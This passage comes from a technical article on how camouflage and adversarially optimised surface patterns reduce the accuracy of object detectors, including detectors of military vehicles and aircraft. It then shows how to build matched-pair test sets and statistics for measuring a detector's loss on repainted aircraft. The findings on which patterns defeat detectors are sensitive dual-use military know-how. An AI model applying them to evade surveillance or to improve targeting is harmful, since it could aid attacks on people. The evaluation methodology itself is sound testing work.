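The researchers optimised the surfaces against either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, a detector built on a vision transformer. On the aerial images, average precision (AP) fell from about 98% to between 11% and 28%. On the everyday photographs, it fell from 86% or 91% to between 12% and 19%.

The paper's physical test used only 15 images, all phone photographs of 3D-printed models with the edited surfaces projected onto them in near darkness. The reported success rate was 100%, but this depends on high confidence thresholds of 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. Some of the altered vehicles may have scored as high as 0.55 or 0.7, and a user with a threshold of 0.5 would still have detected them.

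### What a new surface does without optimisation

Fang and colleagues also come closest to measuring the effect of an ordinary repaint. They first trained their generative model to restyle vehicles without reference to any detector, and they tested those versions separately. The table gives AP for the original vehicles, the restyled ones and those they also optimised.

| Images | Surface imitates | Detector | Original | Restyled only | Restyled and optimised |
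|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | surroundings | Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 92.4% | 18.3% |
| Aerial | surroundings | ViTDet | 97.8% | 85.2% | 13.7% |
| Aerial | object from the scene | Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 77.2% | 27.5% |
| Aerial | object from the scene | ViTDet | 97.8% | 52.9% | 11.1% |
| Everyday | surroundings | Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 67.2% | 15.0% |
| Everyday | surroundings | ViTDet | 91.4% | 73.6% | 19.2% |
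| Everyday | object from the scene | Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 65.1% | 16.6% |
| Everyday | object from the scene | ViTDet | 91.4% | 72.1% | 12.5% |

Restyling alone lowered detectors' scores by 6 to 45 points, while restyling with optimisation lowered them by 69 to 87. The smallest and largest drops from restyling alone came from the same aerial images, so the choice of surface and detector matters a great deal.

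These figures don't apply directly to a repainted aircraft. The new surfaces imitated things in the scene, as traditional camouflage does, whereas a squadron scheme may stand out against pale concrete. The generative model also redrew the vehicle, and small flaws in the drawing may have caused some of the drop in detection. The test measured only whether the detector found a vehicle, but under real camouflage, misidentifying a vehicle may be more common than missing it. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), which used close-up photographs of military vehicles under nets and foliage, describes the vehicles as generally still visible but hard to tell apart.

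Tests on people give a cleaner comparison of optimised and unoptimised patterns. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, covered the clothes of computer-rendered people with angular patches of colour that look much like military "splinter" camouflage. Some patterns were random, and others used the same colours in an arrangement optimised against a version of YOLOv10. AP was 59% to 70% with the random patterns, depending on the colours, and 26% to 29% with the optimised ones.

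The two kinds of pattern would look like the same sort of camouflage to a person, so someone who picks a splinter pattern by eye is unlikely to choose one of the harmful arrangements. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept an optimised arrangement but changed its colours. Fading or a poor paint match might also weaken such a pattern, though the test was entirely digital.

### Effects on other detectors

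People who paint a vehicle seldom know which detector will be used on it, so it matters whether a pattern optimised against one detector also works against others. Liang and colleagues optimised a car pattern against YOLOv3, then tested it on five other detectors of various designs.

| Detector | AP, plain car | AP, patterned car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (the one it was optimised against) | 90.2% | 2.2% |
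| DETR | 97.6% | 6.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 14.6% |
| YOLOX | 95.3% | 22.7% |
| PVT | 90.4% | 28.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7% | 28.1% |

The pattern was less effective on the others but still severely reduced their performance. Fang and colleagues found much the same on aerial images. The surfaces they had optimised against Faster R-CNN reduced its average AP to 23%, and that of three other detectors to between 19% and 34%. Large vision-language models' accuracy at determining whether an aerial image contained a vehicle fell from 96% to about 11%, although the researchers had not optimised the surfaces against them. This is further reason to doubt that a foundation model will recognise vehicles in new paint simply because it is larger or newer.

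In the Fraunhofer test, YOLO versions 9 to 12 lost an average of 37 points of AP, but losses on the same pattern ranged from 18 points for one model to 51 for another.

Most of these comparisons share the weakness that their detectors learned from the same images. All six detectors in the car test and every detector in the Fraunhofer test learned from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Models trained on the same images may come to depend on the same features, so a military detector with its own training images could react differently, for better or worse.

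A later TNO study shows that an adversarial attack's effect can drop sharply when the images change as well as the model. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier. They had recordings in visible light by day and mid-wave infrared by day and night, and trained a separate YOLOv3 on each.

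The study's optimised pattern was a faint overlay on the whole image that changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. Nobody could paint it on a vehicle, so an attacker would have to insert it into the camera feed. The study therefore tests a cyberattack and provides little evidence of how large any effect from paint would be.

With an overlay made for the same kind of recording, the detectors lost on average 75% of their mAP in visible light, 87% in infrared at night and 97% in infrared by day. With an overlay made for a different kind, they lost between 2% and 42%. The overlay made for visible light hardly affected the infrared detectors. The researchers changed the detector whenever they changed the sensor or the time of day, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

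### Distance, angle and light

The TNO video shows the same vehicles at a range of distances. Without an overlay, the infrared daytime detector's mAP fell from 86% at 1,000 m to 10% at 4,500 m. With an overlay optimised only on vehicles at 1,500 m, mAP was between 0% and 15% at every other distance. The average loss was 89% of the original mAP. The drop to 0% at 4,500 m is weak evidence of the overlay's effect, because the detector found so few vehicles there even without the overlay.

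The overlay remained effective at long range partly because it was part of the image, so its details covered the same number of pixels whether the tank was one kilometre away or four. Painted details cover fewer pixels as the vehicle gets farther away, and the desert test suggests that an optimised pattern can stop working as a result.

Liang and colleagues varied the distance to a pattern on the car itself, but only from 5 to 15 m and only in simulation. Their pattern kept AP below 4% throughout. With an earlier pattern called ACTIVE, AP varied more and was 15% at 5 m, 25% at 12.5 m and 37% at 15 m. The researchers explain that distance makes the car harder to detect but also blurs the pattern, which weakens its effect.

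The angle of view mattered more. When the camera was level with the car, the new pattern reduced AP to 13%, partly because the uncovered tyres were still visible. From 15 degrees upwards, AP was zero. At 60 degrees, however, even the plain car had an AP of only 45%, because YOLOv3 was trained mostly on pictures taken near the ground. Satellite images are usually taken from even steeper angles, so these results are a poor guide to them.

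Simulated changes of light and weather made little difference to this pattern. AP was 5% at noon and about 2% at night and in fog. For the plain car, it was 92% at noon and at night, and 79% in fog. Older patterns were more sensitive to these changes. With one called FCA, AP was 53% at sunset but 74% at night. Real sunlight may be harder to simulate than these figures suggest, as the glare on the Jeep showed.

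Fang and colleagues pasted vehicles into new backgrounds, including rainy, foggy and wintry ones. The optimised surfaces still cut average precision from 99.5% to 38.2%. But the researchers changed only the background, so the light on the vehicles stayed the same.

### Tyres and truck stripes

No public trial appears to have measured how much the tyres on Russian bombers or the stripes on Russian trucks reduce detection. Photographs show that crews used both, but the evidence that they work is expert opinion, including Schuyler Moore's remark about the tyres, which The War Zone reported.

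De Cubber and Humphreys gave their opinions on the stripes in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. The article suggests that a detector might rely on forest-green paint and on the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles, but it cites no test. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) states that experts "confirm" the effect, but it only repeats Humphreys's remarks and adds no measurement.

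Both experts are probably right that unfamiliar stripes make a detector somewhat worse. Restyling vehicles without any optimisation lowered detectors' scores by 6 to 45 points, but those tests don't show whether or where the drop from zebra stripes would fall in that range.

The closest test to the tyres is by Adhikari and colleagues, who placed patches of random noise on aircraft. The small patch lowered AP by 6 points and the large one by 47. On a Tu-95, the large patch would cover about 100 square metres, roughly the space a hundred tyres a metre across take up when laid side by side, so a substantial effect from tyres is plausible. But 47 points is not an estimate of that effect, because the noise was a single block of many colours, while tyres are dark, round and spread along the wings and fuselage.

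Even a measured fall in detection would not show how many vehicles the paint saves. RFE/RL reports that the operator of a Hornet, an American attack drone that Ukraine uses, can select a target, which software may have flagged, and that the drone then steers itself to the target. The operator may still spot a striped truck that the software misses, and Humphreys expects people to see through the disguise easily. The stripes would help most where one operator watches several drones and relies on the software to point out what to look at.

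## Building a test set for changed markings

No public test set appears to show the same military aircraft in old and new paint, so a team that wants to know how a repaint affects its detector has to build one. The old and new images should differ in paint and as little else as possible. Ordinary photographs seldom do, because aircraft in different schemes are usually photographed at different airfields and in different light.

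### Standard and extended operating conditions

Automatic target recognition, the older military field of identifying vehicles and aircraft by machine, has a useful convention for such tests. Engineers first test a system under standard operating conditions, where the test images closely resemble the training images. They then test it under extended operating conditions, where they change something, such as the viewing angle or the equipment on a vehicle.

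The best-known example is MSTAR, a US programme that collected radar images of military vehicles in the 1990s. In the standard test, researchers train a system on images taken with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. For the extended tests, they use a steeper angle, such as 30 degrees, or vehicles with different fittings. For example, the system should still identify a T-72 tank as a T-72 when it has extra fuel drums.

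Ordinary paint hardly affects radar, so those tests didn't include repaints. In camera images, a repaint is an extended operating condition like the fuel drums, because it changes how the vehicle looks but not its label. Testers should report the standard and extended scores separately and change one condition at a time. If they change the paint and the viewing angle together, they can't tell which one lowered the score.

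### Listing schemes and choosing changes

For each aircraft in the training images, testers first record the type, paint scheme, markings, any objects on top of it, operator, airfield, date, sensor and, if legible, serial number. A table of types against schemes then shows which combinations are rare or missing. It might show 900 grey F-16s, 60 green ones and none with stripes. It also shows which schemes appear on only one type, since a detector could identify that type from the paint alone.

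The next step is to choose which changes to test. Good candidates include schemes that an air force has announced or already applied to a few aircraft, and measures, such as laying tyres on the aircraft, that crews have used on other types. The change has to be large enough to show in the images, so stripes 10 cm wide are hardly worth testing at 0.3 m per pixel. Testers should also test changes of overall colour separately from bold patterns, because a detector may cope with one and fail on the other.

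Testers also have to merge classes that differ only in paint. The American C-40 transport, for example, is a military version of the Boeing 737, so both belong in one class.

### Holding out whole schemes

Developers often divide their images at random, with perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. Suppose the collection has five images of one striped aircraft, and one of them lands in the test set. Each of the other four has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so there is a 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, chance that at least one is. The detector has then almost certainly trained on the same aircraft in the same paint, so the test is poor evidence of how well it handles stripes it has never seen.

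Exact copies of training images in a test set can inflate a classifier's score. In *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition* (2024), Saeed, Atif and colleagues trained classifiers on MTARSI, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They got a perfect F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 1.0, then found identical images in the training and test sets. On a later version with fewer errors, the score was 0.84. The versions differ in other ways too, so the copies may not explain the whole gap.

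Using photographs of the same airfield for both training and testing can also inflate a score, even if they were taken on different dates. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020), another collection of satellite images, has this kind of overlap. In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, Van Etten measured its effect on a detector of 14 Russian and Chinese aircraft types. Of 75 test airfields, 30 also appeared in the training images. The detector scored 43% higher at those 30 than at the other 45.

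For most types, detection improved only a little at familiar airfields, but for some, such as the Chinese H-6 bomber, it improved a lot. The detector may have benefited from familiar ground, or from seeing the same individual aircraft again in the same paint. The two groups of airfields may also have held different mixes of aircraft. Van Etten's figures do not separate these causes, but they are a good reason to keep all images of an airfield on the same side of the split. This also keeps most individual aircraft on one side, which matters because serial numbers are rarely legible in satellite images.

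To test how a detector handles new paint, developers have to keep every image of one paint scheme out of training, and out of the images they use to set the confidence threshold or decide when to stop training. They can do this with schemes they already have. For example, they can train a detector without the green F-16s, test it on them, then repeat the process with another scheme. Several such trials give a rough idea of how the detector will handle a scheme that no one has painted yet.

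Developers can remove a paint scheme from the training set for one aircraft type or for all types. If they remove only the striped F-16s and keep other striped fighters, the detector is more likely to mistake a striped F-16 for one of those fighters. If they remove all striped aircraft, they test how the detector responds to a pattern that was not on any aircraft in the training set. The scheme may still have appeared in a foundation model's original training images, which the developers usually can't inspect.

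Images of a held-out paint scheme often differ from the training images in other ways too. If all the sand-coloured F-16s in a collection belong to one desert air force, removing them from the training set also removes most of the desert backgrounds. A low score on those aircraft could then come from the unfamiliar background rather than the paint. Matched pairs of images that differ only in the aircraft's paint or markings avoid this problem.

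### Photographs, renders and edited images

A matched pair is two images that share aircraft type, view and setting and differ only in paint or markings. Pairs of real photographs would be the most convincing, but they are hard to find. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* had no real photographs of the same military vehicle before and after camouflage, so it created pairs to train an image editor by using a generative model to remove the camouflage from photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

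One study tested its detector on separate sets of real photographs, 190 of plain vehicles and 303 of camouflaged ones. The detector's mAP was 86.6 on the plain vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. This is good evidence that it did worse on real camouflaged vehicles, but the sets also differed in setting, viewpoint and mix of vehicles, so the whole 30-point drop can't be attributed to camouflage.

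Satellites photograph the same airfields repeatedly, so testers may find an aircraft type on the same apron before and after a repaint. The two images would still need similar sunlight, season and viewing angle. Even a few dozen such pairs would be a valuable check on artificial pairs.

A 3D render gives much tighter control because the tester can change the paint on the model and leave the aircraft, camera and light exactly as they were. For *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) used a flight simulator to make 72,000 images of aircraft in flight, spread evenly over six kinds of weather, three aircraft types and four regions. Each image has a record of its conditions, so testers can pick out, say, all the cloudy scenes. The conditions don't include paint, but those in a similar test set could.

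Renders also differ from photographs in ways that affect detectors. Shermeyer and colleagues trained one Faster R-CNN on renders and another on real satellite images, then tested both on real images. The one trained on renders had an mAP of 55, compared with 73 for the other. Testers who use renders should therefore check that their detector does about as well on renders of aircraft in the old paint as on photographs of them. If it doesn't, its results on renders in the new paint are hard to interpret.

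Edited photographs keep the real background, light and sensor noise, so they are the most practical source of pairs for most teams. But the editing software may change more than the paint.

### Checking that only the paint changed

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the colour and material of objects in real photographs. They found that ordinary editing methods often also alter the surroundings, which they call "edits leakage". To reduce it, they gave the editor a mask marking the object and added controls to preserve its structure.

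Software can check an edited image for leakage. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, used one model to find the edited object and another to trace its outline. Their program aligned the old and new images and compared colour, edges and local structure at each pixel. It accepted an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside had changed. They retried each failed edit once, after which about a fifth passed, and discarded the rest.

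Those limits are too loose for a paint test because they allow more than a quarter of the background to change. Testers can avoid most of the problem by copying the original background back around the edited aircraft, then checking the edge where the two meet.

Changes inside the outline are harder to catch because the check only shows that something changed there, so an aircraft that had gained an engine would pass. Comparing the outlines before and after editing helps, but not with small parts. If a fighter covers 100 pixels and the editor removes a four-pixel canard, the old and new outlines still have an IoU of 0.96. Someone who knows the aircraft should therefore check the engines, tail and wings in each pair of images.

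*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* reports faults of this kind in images edited to add camouflage to vehicles. The editor enlarged a gun barrel in one image and removed the barrel in another. The researchers rejected images with altered outlines, missing parts, invented vehicles, merged objects or camouflage in physically impossible places.

An edited picture can look realistic but no longer show the same subject. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three methods of editing photographs of retinas. People who examined one method's results judged that they showed a different eye more often than the same eye. For two of the methods, a gentler edit preserved more of the eye's identity with little loss of realism. Aircraft testers should likewise use the gentlest edit that produces the new paint or markings.

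Whoever checks the pairs should not see the detector's output, or they may be tempted to reject the images it gets wrong. Using another model as the checker carries a similar risk. Yin and colleagues used a second segmentation model to exclude faulty regions from scoring, but in a paint test, a second model might also fail on new paint and reject the images the test most needs.

Testers also need to know how the editing process itself affects the detector. They can pass each original through the same software without asking for any change, then run the detector on the result. *PRISM* (2025), which describes an editor for medical images, reports a similar check in which reconstructing the images without edits barely changed a classifier's output. However, the editor handled small text poorly. An editor with that fault could garble an aircraft's serial number, so it would be unsuitable for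 testing changes to numbers.

An unchanged image does not show all the effects of editing, because the software has not redrawn the aircraft. A stricter control is to repaint the aircraft in another scheme that the detector already recognises. If the detector's score falls on those images too, the editing is probably the cause.

### Adding negatives

Negatives are images in which the detector should not report the type under test. Without them, a detector that labelled every object "F-16" would get a perfect score on a test of striped F-16s.

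The test set should include painted silhouettes like those at Engels-2 and other ground markings. Shermeyer and colleagues found that their detector trained only on rendered images sometimes reported ground markings, snow patches and airport vehicles as aircraft.

Randomly chosen background is often too easy as a negative example. In *The Aircraft Context Dataset*, Steininger, Widhalm and colleagues cut about 7,000 aircraft-free regions from their images as negatives, and limited the number of source images showing sky so that it would not be too common. For an aircraft test, the most useful negatives are things a detector is likely to confuse with the target. Van Etten found that the detector often confused the Su-27 with the MiG-31, so a test of repainted Su-27s should include MiG-31s. A test of repainted military transports should include civil aircraft of similar size and shape.

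Some of these other aircraft should have the new paint too. If a team later trains its detector on striped F-16s, the detector may learn to label any striped aircraft an F-16. Only striped aircraft of other types would expose that mistake.

### What existing datasets offer

Several public collections could supply images, but none has labels for paint. Besides RarePlanes and the Aircraft Context Dataset, they include *MAR20* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which covers 60 military airfields, and *FAIR1M* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which covers civil airports, harbours and cities. The figures for MTARSI come from its public record, *Muti-type Aircraft of Remote Sensing Images* (2019).

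| Dataset | Real images | Type labels | Information on view and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 253 satellite scenes, about 14,700 aircraft | Role, wings, engines and other features | Location, viewing angle, sun angle, weather |
| MAR20 | 3,842 satellite images, 22,341 aircraft | 20 military types | Angle at which each aircraft is parked |
| FAIR1M | 15,266 satellite images, including ships and vehicles | 10 airliner types and "other-airplane" | Location, resolution, repeat images of some scenes |
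| MTARSI | 9,385 satellite images, one aircraft in each | 20 types, mostly military | None listed |
| Aircraft Context Dataset | About 42,000 video frames, including drones | Aircraft model and broad category | Weather, light, background, occlusion, image quality |

MAR20 is probably the best starting point for military aircraft seen from above. The abstract of the MAR20 paper, by Yu and colleagues, attributes differences within a type to season, light, occlusion and similar causes, and does not mention paint. Someone would have to label the paint on each aircraft to find out whether enough types appear in more than one scheme. At ten seconds per aircraft, one person could label all 22,341 in about 62 hours.

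RarePlanes would also need paint labels, but its locations make it easier to keep each airfield out of either the training set or the test set. Van Etten used a version that names 99 aircraft types, which suits this purpose better than the original features.

FAIR1M could support a civil version of the test, with one airline's livery held out. Sun and colleagues note that aircraft of one type vary in colour, and their collection includes images of the same places in different seasons. They withheld the labels for the test images, a third of the collection, so testers would have to use the rest. Maji and colleagues' ground-level photographs also show the same models in different liveries. Either collection could be used to test whether a detector depends on familiar paint, but results for airliners would be weak evidence about fighters.

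MTARSI is the least suitable dataset. Saeed and colleagues needed twelve specialists to clean it, and found up to ten aircraft types under a single airliner label. Its public record also describes the images as "manually expanded". If that means the dataset includes altered copies of the same pictures, a random split would put copies in both the training and test sets.

The Aircraft Context Dataset is more useful as an example of how to record conditions than as a source of satellite images. Steininger and colleagues kept all frames from one video sequence on the same side of the split. But they had cut many videos into several sequences, so the same aircraft could still appear on both sides.

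### An example with 200 matched pairs

Suppose a detector was trained on grey F-16s in satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel, and an air force starts painting black and white stripes on its F-16s. Each stripe is 1 m wide, or about three pixels. The aircraft is about 15 m long and 10 m across the wings, so it fills a box of roughly 50 by 33 pixels.

The team picks 20 airfields that do not appear in the training images and takes one image of each, ten in high sun and ten in low sun. It selects ten grey F-16s from each image, which gives 200 originals. At this scale, a simple program can make the edits without a generative model. It enlarges each original, draws the stripes over the wings and rear fuselage, keeps the original shading, then reduces the result to the old resolution. This makes every stripe the right width and doesn't change the aircraft's outline.

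| Test images | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Grey F-16s, original images | 200 | F-16 |
| Same images, processed without repainting | 200 | F-16 |
| Same aircraft, repainted in another familiar grey | 200 | F-16 |
| Same aircraft, repainted with stripes | 200 | F-16 |
| Real photographs of striped F-16s | 30, if available | F-16 |
| Other fighters, half of them with the same stripes | 100 | Their own type |
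| Small civil jets | 100 | Anything but F-16 |
| Painted silhouettes and other ground markings | 100 | No box |

In a hypothetical test, the detector correctly names 180 of the originals, 178 of the processed images, 172 of the aircraft in the other grey and 130 of the striped ones. The striped total is 50 lower than the original total, but repainting in a familiar grey already lowers it by eight. The team can therefore reasonably attribute a drop of 42 to the stripes, rather than the full 50 it would have attributed to them without the controls.

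If the detector finds most of the 30 real striped aircraft but only 130 of the 200 edited ones, the team should look for a fault in the drawn stripes before trusting the result. The ten aircraft in each image share the same light and ground, so the 200 pairs give a less precise estimate of the loss in detections than 200 pairs from separate scenes would.

The team should settle the images, labels and confidence threshold before running the detector. If it later trains the detector on striped F-16s, it should keep these 20 airfields out of the new training images. Otherwise it can't use the same test to find out whether the update worked.

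## Measuring the loss of performance

A team can use matched pairs of aircraft in old and new paint to measure how much worse its detector does on the new paint. One overall score isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the detector missed a repainted aircraft or boxed it correctly but gave it the wrong type.

### Finding and naming

Testers measure how well a detector finds aircraft by calculating recall without regard to type. They count an aircraft as found if any box above the confidence threshold matches it, whatever the label. They measure how well the detector names aircraft by calculating type accuracy, the share of found aircraft that have the right label. For a given type, multiplying the two gives the ordinary recall.

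A confusion table shows both, and the wrong labels the detector assigned. In this hypothetical example, testers edited stripes onto 200 grey F-16s and 50 grey Mirage 2000s, a French fighter of similar size.

| Real aircraft | "F-16" | "Mirage 2000" | Another type | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 grey F-16s | 171 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| The same F-16s with stripes | 84 | 30 | 6 | 80 |
| 50 grey Mirage 2000s | 2 | 43 | 1 | 4 |
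| The same Mirages with stripes | 1 | 33 | 2 | 14 |

The detector finds 180 of the grey F-16s (90%) and 120 of the striped ones (60%). It correctly labels 171 of the 180 (95%) and 84 of the 120 (70%). Ordinary recall for the F-16 therefore falls from 85.5% to 42%, because the detector misses more of the striped aircraft and mislabels more of those it finds.

The detector mislabels 36 striped F-16s, 30 of them as "Mirage 2000", but labels only one striped Mirage as "F-16". Stripes apparently make the detector more likely to output "Mirage 2000". Among striped aircraft, 33 of its 63 "Mirage 2000" labels are correct (52%), compared with 43 of 48 among grey ones (90%). These precision figures depend on the mix of aircraft, and this test has four F-16s for every Mirage. With equal numbers, precision for the Mirage label on striped aircraft would be about 81%.

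Testers first need to set counting rules, such as what to do when a detector gives one aircraft two labels. Some detectors remove overlapping boxes only within a class, so they can leave both an "F-16" box and a "Mirage 2000" box on the same aircraft. The simplest rule is to count only the box with the higher confidence score.

The usual overlap test is also harsh on small aircraft. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared drone images, argues that box overlap breaks down as a test of correctness for extremely small objects. A 50-by-33-pixel box that is three pixels off in both directions has an IoU of 0.75. A 20-by-12-pixel box with the same error has an IoU of 0.47, so it counts as a miss at the usual limit of 0.5. If recall on new paint recovers when testers lower that limit to 0.3, the detector is finding the aircraft but placing the boxes badly.

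*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) recommends an error measure that splits into missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. On these measures, a detector called Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects in a set of everyday photographs, with a precision of 89.9% and an average IoU of 0.81. Testers could report the same three figures for each paint scheme, along with how often the detector identifies the aircraft type correctly.

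Faulty test labels can distort all of these figures. Annotators relabelled four public collections of street scenes and everyday photographs for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Experts found that the original labels missed 13% of visible objects in a sample from one collection, COCO. Wrong class labels were much rarer. If labellers overlook the best-camouflaged aircraft in real photographs of a new scheme, the test leaves out the hardest cases and recall looks too high. Edited pairs avoid this problem because the labels for the original image also fit the edited one.

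### How an average hides one paint scheme

Suppose a detector recognises 20 aircraft types, with an AP of 0.90 on each. One in ten of the F-16s in the test set has stripes, and the detector misses every striped one. The AP for the F-16 falls to about 0.81, but the mean AP over all 20 types falls only from 0.90 to 0.896. A team that looks only at the mean would probably dismiss the change as noise.

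Testers should report each combination of type and paint scheme separately, with the number of aircraft in each, because small groups give imprecise results. If a detector finds six of ten aircraft, its true recall could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%.

Results from Smyers and colleagues show why such a breakdown is useful. Their YOLOv8 detector had an overall mAP of 0.866 on simulated aircraft, but it did worse at longer distances and better on the Boeing 737 than on two smaller types. A second detector, trained only on images of Palo Alto in fairly clear weather, had a similar mAP to the first at Palo Alto but did much worse in the three other regions, so testing only at Palo Alto would have missed the difference. Both detectors also did worse in clear weather than under most kinds of cloud, which surprised the researchers. Testers therefore can't rely on intuition to choose which conditions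 to check.

The US military's image-analysis system, Maven, correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

AP is also limited because it covers every confidence level, while the user sees only the boxes above one threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues point out that AP is highest with no threshold, so it can't help anyone choose one. Recall and precision at the user's threshold are more informative.

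### Comparing the pairs

In the confusion table, the detector finds 180 of the F-16s in the old grey paint and 120 in the new striped paint. Each striped image is paired with a grey one, so testers can also compare the detector's results for each aircraft.

| | Found in new paint | Missed in new paint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found in old paint** | 114 | 66 | 180 |
| **Missed in old paint** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
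| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Of the 200 aircraft, 66 are recognised only in the original paint and six only in the new paint, so recall falls by (66 − 6) / 200, or 30 percentage points. The other 128 are either recognised in both paints or missed in both, so they don't affect the difference.

To find how precise this estimate is, give each pair a score of 1 if the detector found the aircraft only in old paint, −1 if only in new paint, and 0 otherwise. The calculation then runs as follows:

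- The mean score is (66 − 6) / 200 = 0.30.
- The mean of the squared scores is (66 + 6) / 200 = 0.36, because both 1 and −1 square to 1.
- The variance is 0.36 − 0.30² = 0.27.
- The standard error of the mean is √(0.27 / 200) = 0.037.
- The 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.037, or 30 ± 7 points.

The loss is therefore probably between 23 and 37 points (30 ± 7). Treating the old and new images as two unrelated samples would have given ± 8 points, so pairing narrows the interval only a little here.

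McNemar's test checks whether chance alone could explain the result. If paint made no difference, an aircraft found in only one of its two images would be equally likely to be found in the old or the new one, so the 72 such aircraft would split about 36 to 36. The test statistic is (66 − 6)² / (66 + 6) = 3,600 / 72 = 50. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 50 far less than once in a billion tests.

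With only a few dozen real pairs, testers should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If a detector misses eight aircraft only after the change and one only before it, the statistic is 49 / 9 = 5.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 20 / 512, or about 4%.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same airfield are not. If the results for aircraft at the same airfield have a correlation of 0.1, and there are ten aircraft per airfield, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the interval widens from ± 7 to about ± 10 points. The McNemar statistic is also divided by 1.9, which reduces it to about 26, still very strong evidence of a loss.

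Bootstrapping avoids guessing the correlation. The team draws 20 airfields at random from its 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates the loss from all the pairs at the airfields drawn. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) uses a similar method for a person detector, resampling 1,650 original photographs 2,000 times and keeping all the altered versions of each photograph together.

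Pairs also allow a fairer comparison of type accuracy. Type accuracy on the new paint covers only the 120 striped aircraft that the detector found, which are probably the easier ones to name. Testers can calculate it on just the 114 aircraft found in both paints. If the detector correctly names 110 of them in grey and 81 with stripes, type accuracy has fallen from 96% to 71% on the same aircraft.

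Testers can subtract any effect of the editing by repeating the analysis with the familiar-grey control images instead of the originals.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

New paint can also make a detector's confidence scores misleading. The usual measure is detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). Testers sort the boxes into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and precision in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more boxes:

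D-ECE = Σ (boxes in group / all boxes) × |average confidence − precision|

The 120 boxes on striped F-16s might divide up like this:

| Confidence | Average confidence | Boxes | Correctly named | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.80 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 50 | 38 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

The D-ECE is (30 × 0 + 40 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.19) / 120, or about 0.11. The gap is widest among the most confident boxes. A full test would also include false boxes on the background.

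The calculation ignores the 80 striped F-16s that have no box. A detector that missed nearly every repainted aircraft could still have a D-ECE of zero on the few it found, so testers should always report recall too. D-ECE also depends on the threshold. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that one had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. Box size can also matter, so *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adjusts confidence for the box's position and size.

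Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the detector. They take labelled images it was not trained on and fit a simple function that converts each raw confidence score into a more accurate one. Kuzucu and colleagues used one such method, isotonic regression, to cut one detector's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 points to 1.3. But when they fitted the function on images from a different collection, the D-ECE on COCO was 14.2 points, worse than with no correction.

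They also fitted corrections on ordinary images and tested them on changed ones, using a related measure that compares confidence with box overlap. The error fell from 18.5 to 10.0 points on foggy street scenes but rose slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2, on photographs from another collection. A correction fitted on old paint may therefore reduce the error on new paint, leave it unchanged or increase it, and finding out which requires labelled images of the new paint.

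*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, notes that some detectors give high scores to wrong boxes, while others give correct boxes such low scores that the threshold removes them.

A threshold that works well on old paint may therefore be too high for new paint. Suppose a team chose 0.5 because it gave 90% recall on grey F-16s and only four false reports across 20 airfields. On striped F-16s, the same threshold gives 60% recall. Lowering it to 0.3 might raise recall to 80% but also increase false reports from four to 25. The user can't apply the lower threshold only to striped aircraft, because the detector doesn't report which aircraft have stripes.

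Becker and colleagues measured how image damage changes the best threshold for a YOLOv10 person detector. They tested it on clean photographs and on versions with 17 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog. The best threshold was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones, but choosing the best threshold for each condition raised the average F1 score only from 0.641 to 0.662. Mild damage barely changes the best threshold, so this average understates the gain in the worst conditions.

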